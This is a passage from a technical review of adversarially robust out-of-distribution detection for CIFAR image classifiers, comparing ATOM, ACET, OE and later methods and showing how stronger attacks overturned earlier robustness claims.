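| CIFAR-10 | Corrupted | 56.25% (90.66%) | 66.93% (88.43%) | 25.26% (95.29%) |
| CIFAR-10 | Attacked | 99.94% (0.34%) | 74.45% (78.05%) | 20.55% (88.94%) |
| CIFAR-10 | Combined | 99.99% (0.16%) | 96.88% (53.71%) | 38.89% (86.71%) |
| CIFAR-100 | Clean | 49.21% (88.05%) | 50.93% (89.29%) | 32.30% (93.06%) |
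| CIFAR-100 | Corrupted | 99.96% (45.01%) | 99.53% (54.19%) | 93.15% (71.96%) |
| CIFAR-100 | Attacked | 100.00% (0.94%) | 76.27% (59.45%) | 38.72% (88.03%) |
| CIFAR-100 | Combined | 100.00% (0.59%) | 99.71% (38.63%) | 93.44% (69.15%) |

ATOM does best in every row, and its lead on attacked inputs is large. It still fails against corruption on CIFAR-100, where the attacker gets 93% of OOD inputs accepted without using gradients. Results also vary widely between the OOD sets that were averaged. On attacked inputs, the CIFAR-10 detector accepted 0.4% of the cropped LSUN images and 53% of the resized ones. None of the six sets is a near-OOD set, such as CIFAR-100 for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

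Chen and colleagues describe the corruptions as unknown to ATOM because it never trains on them. That is slightly generous, since they chose q by its average result on all four tests, including the corrupted and combined ones. They also corrupted only OOD inputs, so they did not test whether ATOM still accepts a familiar picture that is blurred or noisy, as a useful detector should. There is reason to doubt that it would, because Li and colleagues found that training with OE made a classifier less accurate on familiar classes whose appearance had shifted.

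How far ATOM leads ACET depends on the network and the outliers. The table shows the FPR95 on attacked inputs.

| In-distribution set | Network and outliers | ACET | ATOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet, Tiny Images | 74.45% | 20.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide Residual Network, Tiny Images | 40.22% | 33.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet, ImageNet-RC | 17.10% | 7.46% |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet, Tiny Images | 76.27% | 38.72% |
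| CIFAR-100 | Wide Residual Network, Tiny Images | 95.66% | 44.30% |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet, ImageNet-RC | 26.23% | 18.32% |

The 54-point lead on CIFAR-10 shrinks to 7 points with a different network and to 10 with different outliers. Changing the outliers helps ACET more than switching from ACET to ATOM does. Chen and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

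ATOM does little harm to classification accuracy. Its CIFAR-10 classifier labels 95.2% of test images correctly, compared with 94.4% for an ordinary classifier and 91.5% for ACET. If images that the detector wrongly flags also count as errors, ATOM's accuracy falls to 91.3%, slightly below the 91.8% of the ordinary classifier, whose confidence tends to be low on images that it mislabels anyway.

### What selection and adversarial training each contribute

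Chen and colleagues removed selection and perturbation one at a time to separate their effects. Natural training with informative outlier mining (NTOM) selects hard outliers but doesn't perturb them. The other variant perturbs randomly drawn outliers. All figures are FPR95.

| In-distribution set | Training | Clean | Corrupted | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random outliers, perturbed | 2.65% | 42.28% | 44.31% |
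| CIFAR-10 | Selected outliers, unperturbed (NTOM) | 1.87% | 30.58% | 99.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | Selected outliers, perturbed (ATOM) | 1.69% | 25.26% | 20.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | Random outliers, perturbed | 51.50% | 99.70% | 70.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | Selected outliers, unperturbed (NTOM) | 36.94% | 98.17% | 99.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | Selected outliers, perturbed (ATOM) | 32.30% | 93.15% | 38.72% |

Selection gives no protection against PGD without adversarial training, but when combined with it, selection roughly halves the FPR95 on attacked inputs. The first variant also shows that selection accounts for less than half of ATOM's lead over ACET on CIFAR-10. Training the model to assign outliers to an extra class instead of giving them low confidence, along with smaller changes in training, reduces the FPR95 from ACET's 74% to 44%, and selection then reduces it to 21%.

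However, the reason selection helps may not be the one Chen and colleagues give. They also varied q, which sets where in the ranking the 100,000 outliers come from.

| Outliers used in training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.65% | 44.31% | 51.50% | 70.33% |
| Hardest quarter (q = 0) | 2.24% | 36.80% | 44.38% | 68.32% |
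| q = 0.125 | 1.69% | 20.55% | 26.91% | 34.66% |
| q = 0.25 | 2.34% | 24.93% | 32.43% | 40.37% |
| q = 0.5 | 4.03% | 22.39% | 32.30% | 38.72% |
| Easiest quarter (q = 0.75) | 5.35% | 21.87% | 38.56% | 62.66% |

On attacked CIFAR-10, training on the easiest quarter of the outliers gives half the FPR95 of training on a random sample and does about as well as the chosen setting, which would be unlikely if easy outliers were useless. The large improvement on both sets comes from dropping the hardest eighth of the outliers, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from removing pictures of familiar classes. Training on the easiest outliers might also make the detector harder to attack with PGD without making it more robust. On clean inputs, moderately hard outliers work better than easy ones, as the original argument predicts.

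### Hard outliers can be too similar to one another

Later studies tested selection without attacks, with mixed results. Using ImageNet-RC as outliers, Ming and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 4.4% for NTOM and 9.7% for OE on CIFAR-10, but 20.0% for NTOM and 19.5% for OE on CIFAR-100. *DOS* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) makes a cleaner comparison, using the same extra-class loss with different ways of choosing outliers. Its ImageNet-10 benchmark contains ten ImageNet classes and takes its outliers from the other 990. All figures are FPR95.

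| In-distribution set and outliers | Random | NTOM | DOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 300,000 Tiny Images | 39.9% | 50.2% | 24.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ImageNet-RC | 7.6% | 8.0% | 3.2% |
| ImageNet-10, other ImageNet classes | 28.5% | 52.6% | 20.7% |

NTOM does worse than random selection in all three rows. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety among the selected outliers. When they sorted the outliers into six clusters of similar images, one cluster held nearly twice as many of the hardest ones as another. A detector trained on them has a boundary that is tight in some places and loose in others. DOS, or diverse outlier sampling, divides each batch of candidates into clusters and takes the hardest outlier from each. Jiang and colleagues used default settings for every method, so a better choice of q might have narrowed NTOM's gap.

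POEM, the method of Ming and colleagues, gets variety differently, by repeatedly drawing a plausible boundary at random and selecting outliers close to it, instead of relying on a single estimate. With the same extra-class loss as NTOM, it lowered the FPR95 from 4.4% to 2.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 20.0% to 17.1% on CIFAR-100. Classifiers with some rare classes need another kind of variety, so *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) selects some outliers that resemble the common classes, some that resemble the rare classes and some that resemble neither.

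Selection methods can only choose outliers that are already in the collection. *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation* (2023), which introduced DivOE, points out that these methods assume the outliers already cover the region near the boundary. Yao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, mix outliers together to create variety that the collection lacks. None of these results shows whether more varied outliers would also make ATOM more robust to attack.

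### How strong was the attack?

The robustness figures for ATOM come from Chen and colleagues' own attacks, so the worst-case AUC may be lower and the worst-case FPR95 higher. Against ATOM, they used PGD to minimise the probability of the outlier class, which is the right target. Against ACET and OE, they used it to maximise the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution. This is only a substitute for maximising confidence, because an attack can raise the cross-entropy by making one class extremely unlikely. An attack that maximised confidence directly might have damaged ACET even more.

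Chen and colleagues also ran a stronger version of the attack, with 100 steps and five restarts. ATOM's AUC fell from 88.9% to 83.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 88.0% to 82.3% on CIFAR-100, while its FPR95 rose to 26.9% and 45.1%, respectively. ATOM still did much better than ACET, but a drop of five or six points in AUC under a moderately stronger attack suggests that the original attack had missed many harmful perturbations.

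The CIFAR-100 detector's result on house numbers looks especially suspicious, because its FPR95 of 37.78% and AUC of 93.68% were exactly the same on clean images and after the 40-step attack. Corruption, which doesn't rely on gradients, raised the FPR95 to 99.54%. Corruptions can change an image by far more than the 8/255 allowed in the attack, so this doesn't prove that a change within that limit would have fooled the detector. But even a robust detector's scores should move a little when an attacker can adjust 3,072 values. More likely, the score was flat around these images, so PGD had no gradient to follow.

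## Did the robustness of ACET and ATOM survive stronger attacks?

The robustness of ACET and ATOM mostly did not survive stronger attacks. Meinke and colleagues attacked the ATOM detector for CIFAR-100 that Chen and colleagues had released, whose scores on house numbers had looked suspiciously steady. They allowed changes of only 0.01 per pixel value, less than a third of the original 8/255, and the AUC on house numbers still fell from 93.6% to 0.2%. ACET did better on CIFAR-10, where its released classifier withstood the same attacks well, but its CIFAR-100 classifier failed as completely as ATOM's. Retraining both methods on other outliers changed the results again.

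### Why a stalled attack looks like robustness

PGD uses only the sign of each entry in the gradient, so it works as well with a tiny gradient as with a large one. But if adversarial training has made the score completely flat around an image, the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it is, no matter how many steps it runs.

Starting again from random points helps less than one might expect. Suppose the score rises only when a certain ReLU unit becomes active, which happens when its input

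t = b + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w₃₀₇₂u₃₀₇₂

is above zero. At the unperturbed image t is −1, so the unit outputs zero and passes no gradient back. If every weight has a size of 0.065, an attacker who moves every pixel value by 0.01 in the right direction raises t by

0.01 · 3,072 · 0.065 ≈ 2.0

which easily activates the unit. A random point in the ball raises some pixel values and lowers others, so most of the contributions cancel and t typically moves by only about 0.02. No realistic number of random restarts would activate the unit.

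A real network has many units, and PGD stalls only where all the useful ones are inactive. Still, the example suggests why Chen and colleagues' own stronger attack did little extra damage to ATOM, since adding steps and random starts mostly repeats the same failure.

### The 2022 attack suite

Meinke and colleagues therefore combined attacks that fail in different ways. For each image they kept the most familiar-looking version that any of the attacks found, so adding an attack could only lower the AAUC. On the CIFAR models they used:

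- **APGD**, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with 500 steps and five random restarts.
- **PGD with momentum and backtracking**, with 200 steps from each of seven starting points. The step size begins at 0.1, ten times the radius, so early steps can cross the whole ball. It halves whenever a step fails to raise the score and grows by 10% otherwise.
- **Square Attack**, which needs no gradients. It changes square patches of the image at random, keeps a change if the score rises, and may query the detector 5,000 times per image.

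The starting points matter as much as the number of steps. Three of the seven are random points in the ball, and three are copies of the image with very faint noise, which helps if the gradient vanishes at the image but not right beside it. The last is the image with its contrast lowered as far as the ball allows. This darkens bright regions and brightens dark ones, so neighbouring pixels tend to move together. In the example above, this coordinated change could shift t much further than random noise. Square Attack has the same advantage because it moves a whole patch in one direction.

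In total, the suite evaluates each image roughly 9,000 times, compared with 40 in the original attack on ATOM. To limit the computation, Meinke and colleagues attacked 1,000 images from each OOD set except LSUN classrooms, from which they used 300.

They also checked the strength of the suite on their own detector, whose score has proven upper limits. On each of the main test sets, the attacks brought the AUC within 1.4 points of the lowest value the proof allowed. This suggests the suite is strong, but it doesn't show that the attacks work equally well on ATOM and ACET, whose scores may be flat in other places. Meinke and colleagues think a more sophisticated attack could well lower the figures further.

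An attack can also fail because it has the wrong target. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) criticises earlier studies for attacking the classifier's label instead of the detection score, or for allowing only tiny changes such as 1/255. Neither criticism applies to the original test of ATOM, so that test's weakness must have been in its search for adversarial changes.

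### The released models

Meinke and colleagues tested the released ATOM and ACET models, which were trained with Tiny Images as outliers, at the same radius of 0.01. The table gives the AAUC for both models and, for comparison, for their own OE classifier.

| In-distribution set | OOD inputs | OE | ATOM | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 6.0% | 14.4% | 80.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.4% | 8.6% | 87.6% |
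| CIFAR-10 | LSUN classrooms | 15.2% | 40.0% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smooth noise | 11.3% | 18.8% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN classrooms | 4.6% | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Smooth noise | 0.9% | 15.0% | 0.3% |

Meinke and colleagues call the original claims "a case of gross overestimation of robustness". That is fair for three of the four models. ATOM's CIFAR-10 detector has a clean AUC of at least 93.7% on all four OOD sets, but under attack it usually ranks OOD inputs as more in-distribution than real CIFAR-10 images. Both CIFAR-100 models are about as vulnerable as OE, which uses no adversarial training. ACET on CIFAR-10 is the exception. The attacks lower its AUC by 2 to 11 points, and it remains a useful detector on every set.

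The smaller radius makes the evidence against ATOM stronger. Any change within 0.01 is also within 8/255, so an attacker with the larger radius can lower the AUC at least as much. The CIFAR-10 detector's worst-case AUC on those house numbers therefore can't exceed 8.6% at 8/255. Chen and colleagues' published averages imply an AUC of about 99.6% on house numbers at 8/255, the same as without an attack, so their PGD attack apparently had no effect on these images, just as on CIFAR-100.

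Both groups tested the same networks, so differences in training can't explain this gap. The classification accuracies match to the second decimal place, and Meinke and colleagues also measured a clean AUC of 99.6% on house numbers. Only the attack and the sample of test images differ, and a sample of 1,000 images is large enough to rule out chance.

For ACET on CIFAR-10, the two sets of results are compatible. Chen and colleagues' attack at 8/255 lowered its AUC on house numbers to 69.4%, below the 87.6% at 0.01, as expected with a larger radius. Their weak attack made ACET look much less robust than ATOM because it found gradients to follow on ACET but few on ATOM. Under the stronger attack, ACET is the more robust of the two on CIFAR-10. A poor score under a weak attack can therefore be a better sign than a perfect one, because it shows that the attack is working.

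### The models retrained with OpenImages

Meinke and colleagues also retrained both methods with the original code, but used OpenImages as outliers, a ResNet-18 instead of a DenseNet, and a training radius of 0.01. The table gives the clean AUC and the AAUC at radius 0.01.

| In-distribution set | OOD inputs | ATOM, clean | ATOM, attacked | ACET, clean | ACET, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
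| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 78.3% | 21.7% | 86.0% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 94.4% | 24.1% | 99.3% | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN classrooms | 79.8% | 20.1% | 89.2% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smooth noise | 99.5% | 73.2% | 99.9% | 40.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 78.3% | 50.3% | 73.0% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 91.1% | 67.0% | 97.8% | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN classrooms | 95.9% | 75.6% | 75.8% | 2.6% |
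| CIFAR-100 | Smooth noise | 98.2% | 80.7% | 99.9% | 12.8% |

This time ACET fails on both in-distribution sets, and OE stays below 3% throughout. ATOM keeps a good deal of robustness on CIFAR-100, where the released version had none, but its classifier there labels only 68.3% of test images correctly, compared with 77.3% for OE.

Even that model would be of little use at the usual threshold, since its FPR95 under attack is between 86.0% and 99.6%, depending on the OOD set. The range for the CIFAR-10 version of ATOM is 86.1% to 100%. For ACET, it is 89.0% to 100% on CIFAR-10 and 98.2% to 100% on CIFAR-100.

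The limited robustness of the CIFAR-10 models also disappears when the attacker gets a larger radius. At 8/255, AAUC is between 0.2% and 9.6% for ATOM and between 0.8% and 3.8% for ACET. These models were trained only against changes of 0.01, and their protection doesn't extend to larger ones. We can't tell from these results how well they would have done if trained at 8/255.

### Large differences between test sets

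On further OOD sets, the robustness of the retrained CIFAR-10 models varies enormously. All the figures below are for a radius of 0.01.

| OOD inputs | ATOM, clean | ATOM, attacked | ACET, clean | ACET, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN crops | 77.3% | 12.1% | 89.2% | 2.5% |
| LSUN_resize | 100.0% | 98.4% | 100.0% | 91.3% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 100.0% | 98.8% | 100.0% | 92.1% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 82.6% | 22.0% | 88.0% | 3.4% |
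| Textures | 97.5% | 74.7% | 98.0% | 41.6% |
| Tiny Images | 82.8% | 26.7% | 89.0% | 7.8% |
| OpenImages test pictures | 73.4% | 22.3% | 81.7% | 5.6% |

ATOM's AAUC is 12.1% on the cropped LSUN pictures and 98.4% on the resized ones. Both sets show the same kinds of scenes, so the subject of the pictures can't explain the difference. LSUN_resize and iSUN are the two scene sets that come as small images, and they may carry traces of resizing strong enough to survive a change of 0.01. If so, the models have learned to recognise a kind of image processing robustly, and testing only on these two sets would make ATOM and ACET appear to have solved the problem.

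The result on OpenImages is stranger, because these pictures come from the same source as the training outliers and should be easy to detect. Without an attack, OE gets an AUC of 99.7% on them, but ATOM gets only 73.4%. One possible reason is that OE relies on faint traces of image processing, which adversarial training makes unreliable because the perturbations can erase them. ATOM and ACET would then have to tell the pictures apart by larger features, which is harder when the outliers include many ordinary objects.

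ATOM's CIFAR-100 model is far more consistent. Its AAUC on the same seven sets ranges from 58.9% to 73.7%, so its robustness doesn't seem to depend on one peculiarity of the test images.

We can learn little about any of these models from uniform noise. ATOM and ACET keep an AAUC of almost 100% on it, but OE also keeps 98.2% on CIFAR-10. Meinke and colleagues are unsure whether a better attack would lower these scores.

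### Later re-tests

In *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023) used the same attack settings and radius, but averaged the results over eight OOD sets. Two of those sets consist of random noise, which matters when comparing their results with the ones above. They tested the released models and then their own ResNet-18 versions, trained with 50,000 OpenImages images as outliers. The table gives the average AAUC, with the FPR95 under attack in brackets.

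| Models | In-distribution set | OE | ATOM | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | CIFAR-10 | 37.91% (70.26%) | 44.65% (62.65%) | 93.01% (32.15%) |
| Released | CIFAR-100 | 22.79% (87.74%) | 31.52% (73.69%) | 27.68% (74.99%) |
| Retrained | CIFAR-10 | 37.95% (74.91%) | 62.79% (51.56%) | 65.21% (50.29%) |
| Retrained | CIFAR-100 | 17.90% (99.41%) | not listed | 52.49% (60.39%) |

The figures for the released models agree with the earlier ones once we take the noise sets out of the averages. If the AAUC on both noise sets is about 100% for CIFAR-10, the average over the six sets of real images is about 17% for OE, 26% for ATOM and 91% for ACET. ACET's CIFAR-10 classifier is again the only robust one, and the only released model with a fairly low FPR95 under attack. But if it rejects all of the noise, it still accepts about 43% of the attacked real images.

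The retrained models are closer to those of Meinke and colleagues than they first appear. On the six OOD sets the two studies share, which include uniform noise, Meinke and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results average 55% for ATOM, 41% for ACET and 20% for OE. ATOM's 62.79% in the later study therefore does not show an improvement, since the second noise set alone could account for most of the difference. ACET does seem to have done better in the later study. Franco and colleagues changed only the architecture and input scaling in the original code, so they presumably trained at 8/255. A model trained against changes of that size has some margin at 0.01.

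The comparison isn't exact, because Franco and colleagues used confidence as the detection score for every method, whereas ATOM's own score is the probability of the outlier class.

Franco and colleagues list a GAUC of 97.63% and an AAUC of 62.79% for the retrained ATOM model, both for changes of up to 0.01 per pixel value. These figures can't both be right, because a GAUC can't exceed the AAUC of the same score.

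The mistake seems to be in the guarantee. The guaranteed FPR95 for the same model is 0.00%, which would mean that the detector never accepts an OOD input as in-distribution, even under attack, yet it accepted 8.7% of them without an attack. The same bounding method also gave a GAUC of 0.00% for the released ATOM model and for the retrained OE and ACET classifiers. Perhaps the bounds and the attacked scores refer to different outputs of the network, but we can't tell from the published figures. The AAUC may still be correct, because it comes from actual attacks and doesn't depend on the bound.

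A more recent test looks more favourable to ATOM but uses a weaker attack. In *HALO*, Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) retrained OE and ATOM on CIFAR-10 to compare them with their own method. They used ResNet-18 networks, outliers from 597 categories related to Tiny ImageNet, and ten PGD steps during training instead of ATOM's original five. They then ran a single 40-step PGD attack on the OOD inputs at 8/255.

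| OOD inputs | ATOM, clean | ATOM, attacked | OE, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 91.4% | 49.8% | 0.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 97.3% | 61.5% | 0.5% |
| SVHN | 98.9% | 51.3% | 0.0% |
| Textures | 98.8% | 76.8% | 5.1% |
| Places365 | 96.8% | 59.2% | 0.1% |
| MNIST | 97.2% | 89.2% | 0.0% |

ATOM is again much better than OE, but on CIFAR-100 and house numbers it does no better than chance. Its average AAUC of about 65% is far below the 88.9% that Chen and colleagues had reported for their original attack, though the OOD sets and the training differ. The true worst case could be much lower, because these results come from a 40-step PGD attack, which had failed to expose the released models. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also ran attacks without access to the model's gradients, but only to check their own method. They did not test ACET.

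### Weak attacks, unstable training or different data?

The original robustness figures for the released ATOM models were too high because the attacks were weak. Weak attacks don't explain why ACET is robust on CIFAR-10 when trained with Tiny Images but not with OpenImages, or why ATOM shows the opposite change on CIFAR-100. Those differences appear under the same attack suite, so they must come from the models.

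A model's robustness may be related to its classification accuracy. For each of the eight models that Meinke and colleagues tested, the table compares its accuracy with that of an OE classifier that used the same outlier collection. The last column gives the range of the model's AAUC over the four main OOD sets at a radius of 0.01.

| Method and in-distribution set | Outliers | Accuracy | Accuracy of OE | AAUC |
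|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM, CIFAR-10 | Tiny Images | 95.2% | 95.5% | 8.6–40.0% |
| ACET, CIFAR-10 | Tiny Images | 91.5% | 95.5% | 80.5–98.3% |
| ATOM, CIFAR-100 | Tiny Images | 75.1% | 77.3% | 0.2–15.0% |
| ACET, CIFAR-100 | Tiny Images | 74.4% | 77.3% | 0.0–2.1% |
| ATOM, CIFAR-10 | OpenImages | 93.6% | 94.9% | 20.1–73.2% |
| ACET, CIFAR-10 | OpenImages | 93.4% | 94.9% | 3.7–40.2% |
| ATOM, CIFAR-100 | OpenImages | 68.3% | 77.3% | 50.3–80.7% |
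| ACET, CIFAR-100 | OpenImages | 73.0% | 77.3% | 0.7–12.8% |

The two clearly robust models are 4 and 9 points less accurate than OE. Of the other six, only ACET on CIFAR-100 with OpenImages lost as much as 4 points, and it gained almost no robustness, so losing accuracy doesn't guarantee robustness. Still, none of these models became robust without losing accuracy. This casts doubt on ATOM's apparent accuracy advantage, because the models that showed it turned out not to be robust.

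Unstable training probably accounts for part of the pattern. Meinke and colleagues report that ATOM and ACET gave inconsistent results and that some runs produced almost no robustness. A plausible reason is that a five-step training attack is poor at distinguishing a robust score from one that is merely flat where PGD starts, so small differences between runs could decide which of the two the network learns. Lyons Keenan and colleagues used ten steps, which may have helped ATOM.

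The outliers probably matter too. On CIFAR-10, the released ACET model did about as well under attack as the ACET classifier that Bitterwolf and colleagues trained separately on Tiny Images, so its success did not come from one lucky training run. But ACET was not robust on CIFAR-100 even when trained with Tiny Images, so the choice of outliers can't fully explain the results.

The effect of the architecture is harder to judge because Meinke and colleagues changed the network, the outliers and the training radius together when they retrained the models. Any of these changes could have helped ATOM on CIFAR-100 or hurt ACET on CIFAR-10. Separating their effects would take several training runs per setting, with one factor changed at a time and the full attack suite applied to every model.

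## What if the attacker also alters familiar inputs?

ATOM has almost no protection against an attacker who makes familiar images look unfamiliar. Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked only the in-distribution images, using 100 steps of PGD at a radius of 8/255. ATOM's AUC fell from 98.3% to 15.6% when those images came from CIFAR-10, and from 92.5% to 8.9% when they came from CIFAR-100. Chen and colleagues did not design ATOM for this attack, so how much the failure matters depends on which attacks a detector should withstand.

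### Should a detector resist both attacks?

Meinke and colleagues protect only OOD inputs, because robustness on familiar inputs reduces accuracy and a strangely perturbed familiar picture may reasonably count as unfamiliar. Azizmalayeri and colleagues reply that a change of 8/255 does not alter what a picture shows, so it is a mistake to flag a slightly altered picture of a cat.

Which view is better depends on what happens after an image is flagged. If a person looks at every flagged image, it is useful to flag a tampered picture of a cat, because the tampering is worth knowing about. But if a flag stops a machine, flagging tampered pictures lets an attacker stop the machine at will.

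Detectors may also flag familiar pictures that no attacker has altered. Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, added random noise to CIFAR-10 images and to CIFAR-100 images used as OOD inputs, and ATOM's AUC fell from 94.2% to 57.3%. Some of that drop may come from noisy OOD inputs looking more familiar, but a detector that works only on clean pictures is still hard to justify using.

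The two kinds of robustness rarely conflict outright. They do so only if some picture lies within ε of both a familiar image x and an OOD image z, which requires every pixel value of x and z to agree to within 2ε. For ε = 8/255, 2ε is about 0.063, and two unrelated photographs almost always differ by more than this in at least one pixel value. A perfect detector could therefore resist both attacks, but a real network may still have to give up some of one kind of robustness to gain the other. In a two-dimensional example, Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that perturbing only the outliers during training pulled the boundary tightly around the familiar data, so smaller changes to familiar inputs could push them across it.

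### Perturbing both kinds of training image

ALOE, an earlier method by Chen and colleagues, takes OE's loss and replaces both averages with worst cases:

loss = average over in-distribution images (x, y) of [ max −ln p(y | u) ] + λ · average over outliers z of [ max −(1/K) · Σₖ ln p(k | v) ], with the maxima over all u in B(x, ε) and all v in B(z, ε)

PGD approximates both maxima. The first term protects both the label and the detection score. If the probability of the correct class stays above 90% throughout the ball, the confidence does too, so the attacker can't change the label or cause a false alarm. The second term trains on adversarially perturbed outliers, as ACET does, but with OE's uniform target.

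RATIO (2020) uses the same objective but limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation instead of the change to each pixel value. Meinke and Hein, two of its three authors, later argued for protecting only OOD inputs.

### Most earlier defences did worse than chance

Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested ALOE and other defences against PGD attacks on the detection score, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. They averaged the results over eight OOD sets, including handwritten digits, scenes, birds and flowers. The table gives the AUC with confidence as the score, except for their own method, ATD, which uses a separate discriminator. Helper-based adversarial training (HAT) loses less accuracy than standard adversarial training. OSAD adds denoising layers and trains the network to reconstruct clean images from attacked ones.

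| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | In-distribution attacked | OOD attacked | Both attacked | CIFAR-100, both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained vision transformer | 97.5% | 44.8% | 17.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial training, no outliers | 73.5% | 46.2% | 44.2% | 17.4% | 8.5% |
| HAT, no outliers | 77.0% | 56.0% | 54.8% | 32.5% | 17.6% |
| OSAD, no outliers | 69.8% | 41.1% | 40.7% | 15.4% | 5.5% |
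| Adversarial training, unperturbed outliers | 78.0% | 54.4% | 52.7% | 28.5% | 15.7% |
| ALOE | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% | 12.7% |
| ATD | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% | 55.3% |

Other detection scores helped, but even the best earlier results under the two-sided attack, from HAT, were only 41.5% on CIFAR-10 and 36.3% on CIFAR-100. These figures may still be too high, because the attack on the earlier defences used only ten PGD steps from a single random start.

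The results without an attack support Meinke and colleagues' worry that adversarial training hurts performance on clean inputs. The adversarially trained classifiers separate CIFAR-10 from the OOD sets much less well than the vision transformer does, and ALOE closes only part of that gap.

The two-sided attack is unusually harsh because it narrows the gap between familiar and OOD scores from both ends. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues halved the radius to 4/255, ATD kept an AUC of 88.3% on CIFAR-10 under the two-sided attack, close to its 84% and 86% under the one-sided attacks at 8/255. HAT with its best score shows the same pattern. The "worse than chance" results therefore partly reflect a doubled budget. Azizmalayeri and colleagues consider one-sided attacks more realistic, and under those HAT and ALOE stay somewhat above 50% on CIFAR-10.

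OSAD looked more robust in its original evaluation, where the attack targeted the label. That attack lowers its accuracy to 41.9%, but the AUC with its best detection score is still 81.3%, barely below the 82.7% it reaches without an attack. An attack on the detection score lowers the AUC to 54.4%. The difference makes sense because the detector still rates an image as familiar when the classifier confidently gives it the wrong label, such as calling a cat a truck.

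### What happens to the labels of ATOM and ACET

ATOM's lack of protection for familiar inputs also affects classification. Franco and colleagues used AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, to try to make the released ATOM and ACET models misclassify altered CIFAR-10 test images.

| Classifier | Accuracy, clean | Radius 2/255 | Radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
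| OE | 95.5% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| ATOM | 92.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ACET | 91.5% | 69.0% | 6.0% |

Franco and colleagues attribute ATOM's zero to its extra class, because any slight perturbation of a familiar image triggers the outlier output. This is a plausible side effect of ATOM's training, which perturbs outliers but never familiar images, so the perturbation itself becomes a reliable sign of an outlier. ACET also perturbs only outliers, but its network has no outlier class to outscore the correct label, so it can become less confident about a perturbed image of a cat and still classify it as a cat.

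ATOM's 0% is less bad than it sounds, because an image that lands in its outlier class at least gets flagged. An ordinary classifier keeps only about 2%, and its errors are wrong labels. ACET's 69% is surprising because ACET never trained on perturbed familiar images. The result may be connected to the same released model's resistance to attacks on OOD inputs, but ACET loses most of this accuracy at 8/255.

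### Generating better outliers

Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that ALOE works only when its outliers resemble the OOD inputs it meets later. Their adversarially trained discriminator (ATD) adds generated outliers to real ones:

1. Take a classifier trained with HAT and remove its last layer, which leaves a network f that turns images into fairly robust features.
2. Train a generator G to turn random noise r into artificial features that resemble those of familiar images.
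3. Train a discriminator D to give high values to familiar features and low values to real and generated outliers, while PGD perturbs the familiar images and the real outliers.

The discriminator maximises

average of log min D(f(u)) + α · average of log(1 − max D(f(v))) + (1 − α) · average of log(1 − D(G(r)))

where u ranges over the ball around a familiar image, v over the ball around a real outlier, and α is 0.5. The generator works against the discriminator by trying to minimise the last term. It produces features instead of whole images because these are easier to generate. ATD does not perturb the generated outliers, since the generator already makes them deceptive and perturbing them lowered the AUC. The real outliers are photographs of food.

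ATD's robustness depends most on the features. Replacing HAT with an ordinary classifier lowered the two-sided AUC on CIFAR-10 from 69.3% to 2.9%. Keeping HAT but training the discriminator without perturbation lowered it only to 51.1%.

The attacks on ATD were reasonably well adapted. PGD ran for 100 steps through the whole detector, and AutoAttack lowered the two-sided AUC only from 69.3% to 68.8%. Perturbed images made for other models did much less damage. ATD uses its random generator only in training, so an attacker doesn't need to average over randomness. However, in the same comparison, ATOM's CIFAR-100 detector kept an AUC of 72.8% when PGD attacked only the OOD inputs, nearly matching ATD's 73.9%. Meinke and colleagues' attack suite had broken the released version of that detector at less than a third of the radius, so PGD alone may again have missed the worst changes.

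Changing the training outliers can also make ATD and ALOE less robust. In *RODEO*, Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2024) replaced the Tiny ImageNet training outliers with house numbers, digits or noise. Both detectors then did notably worse at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, especially under attack.

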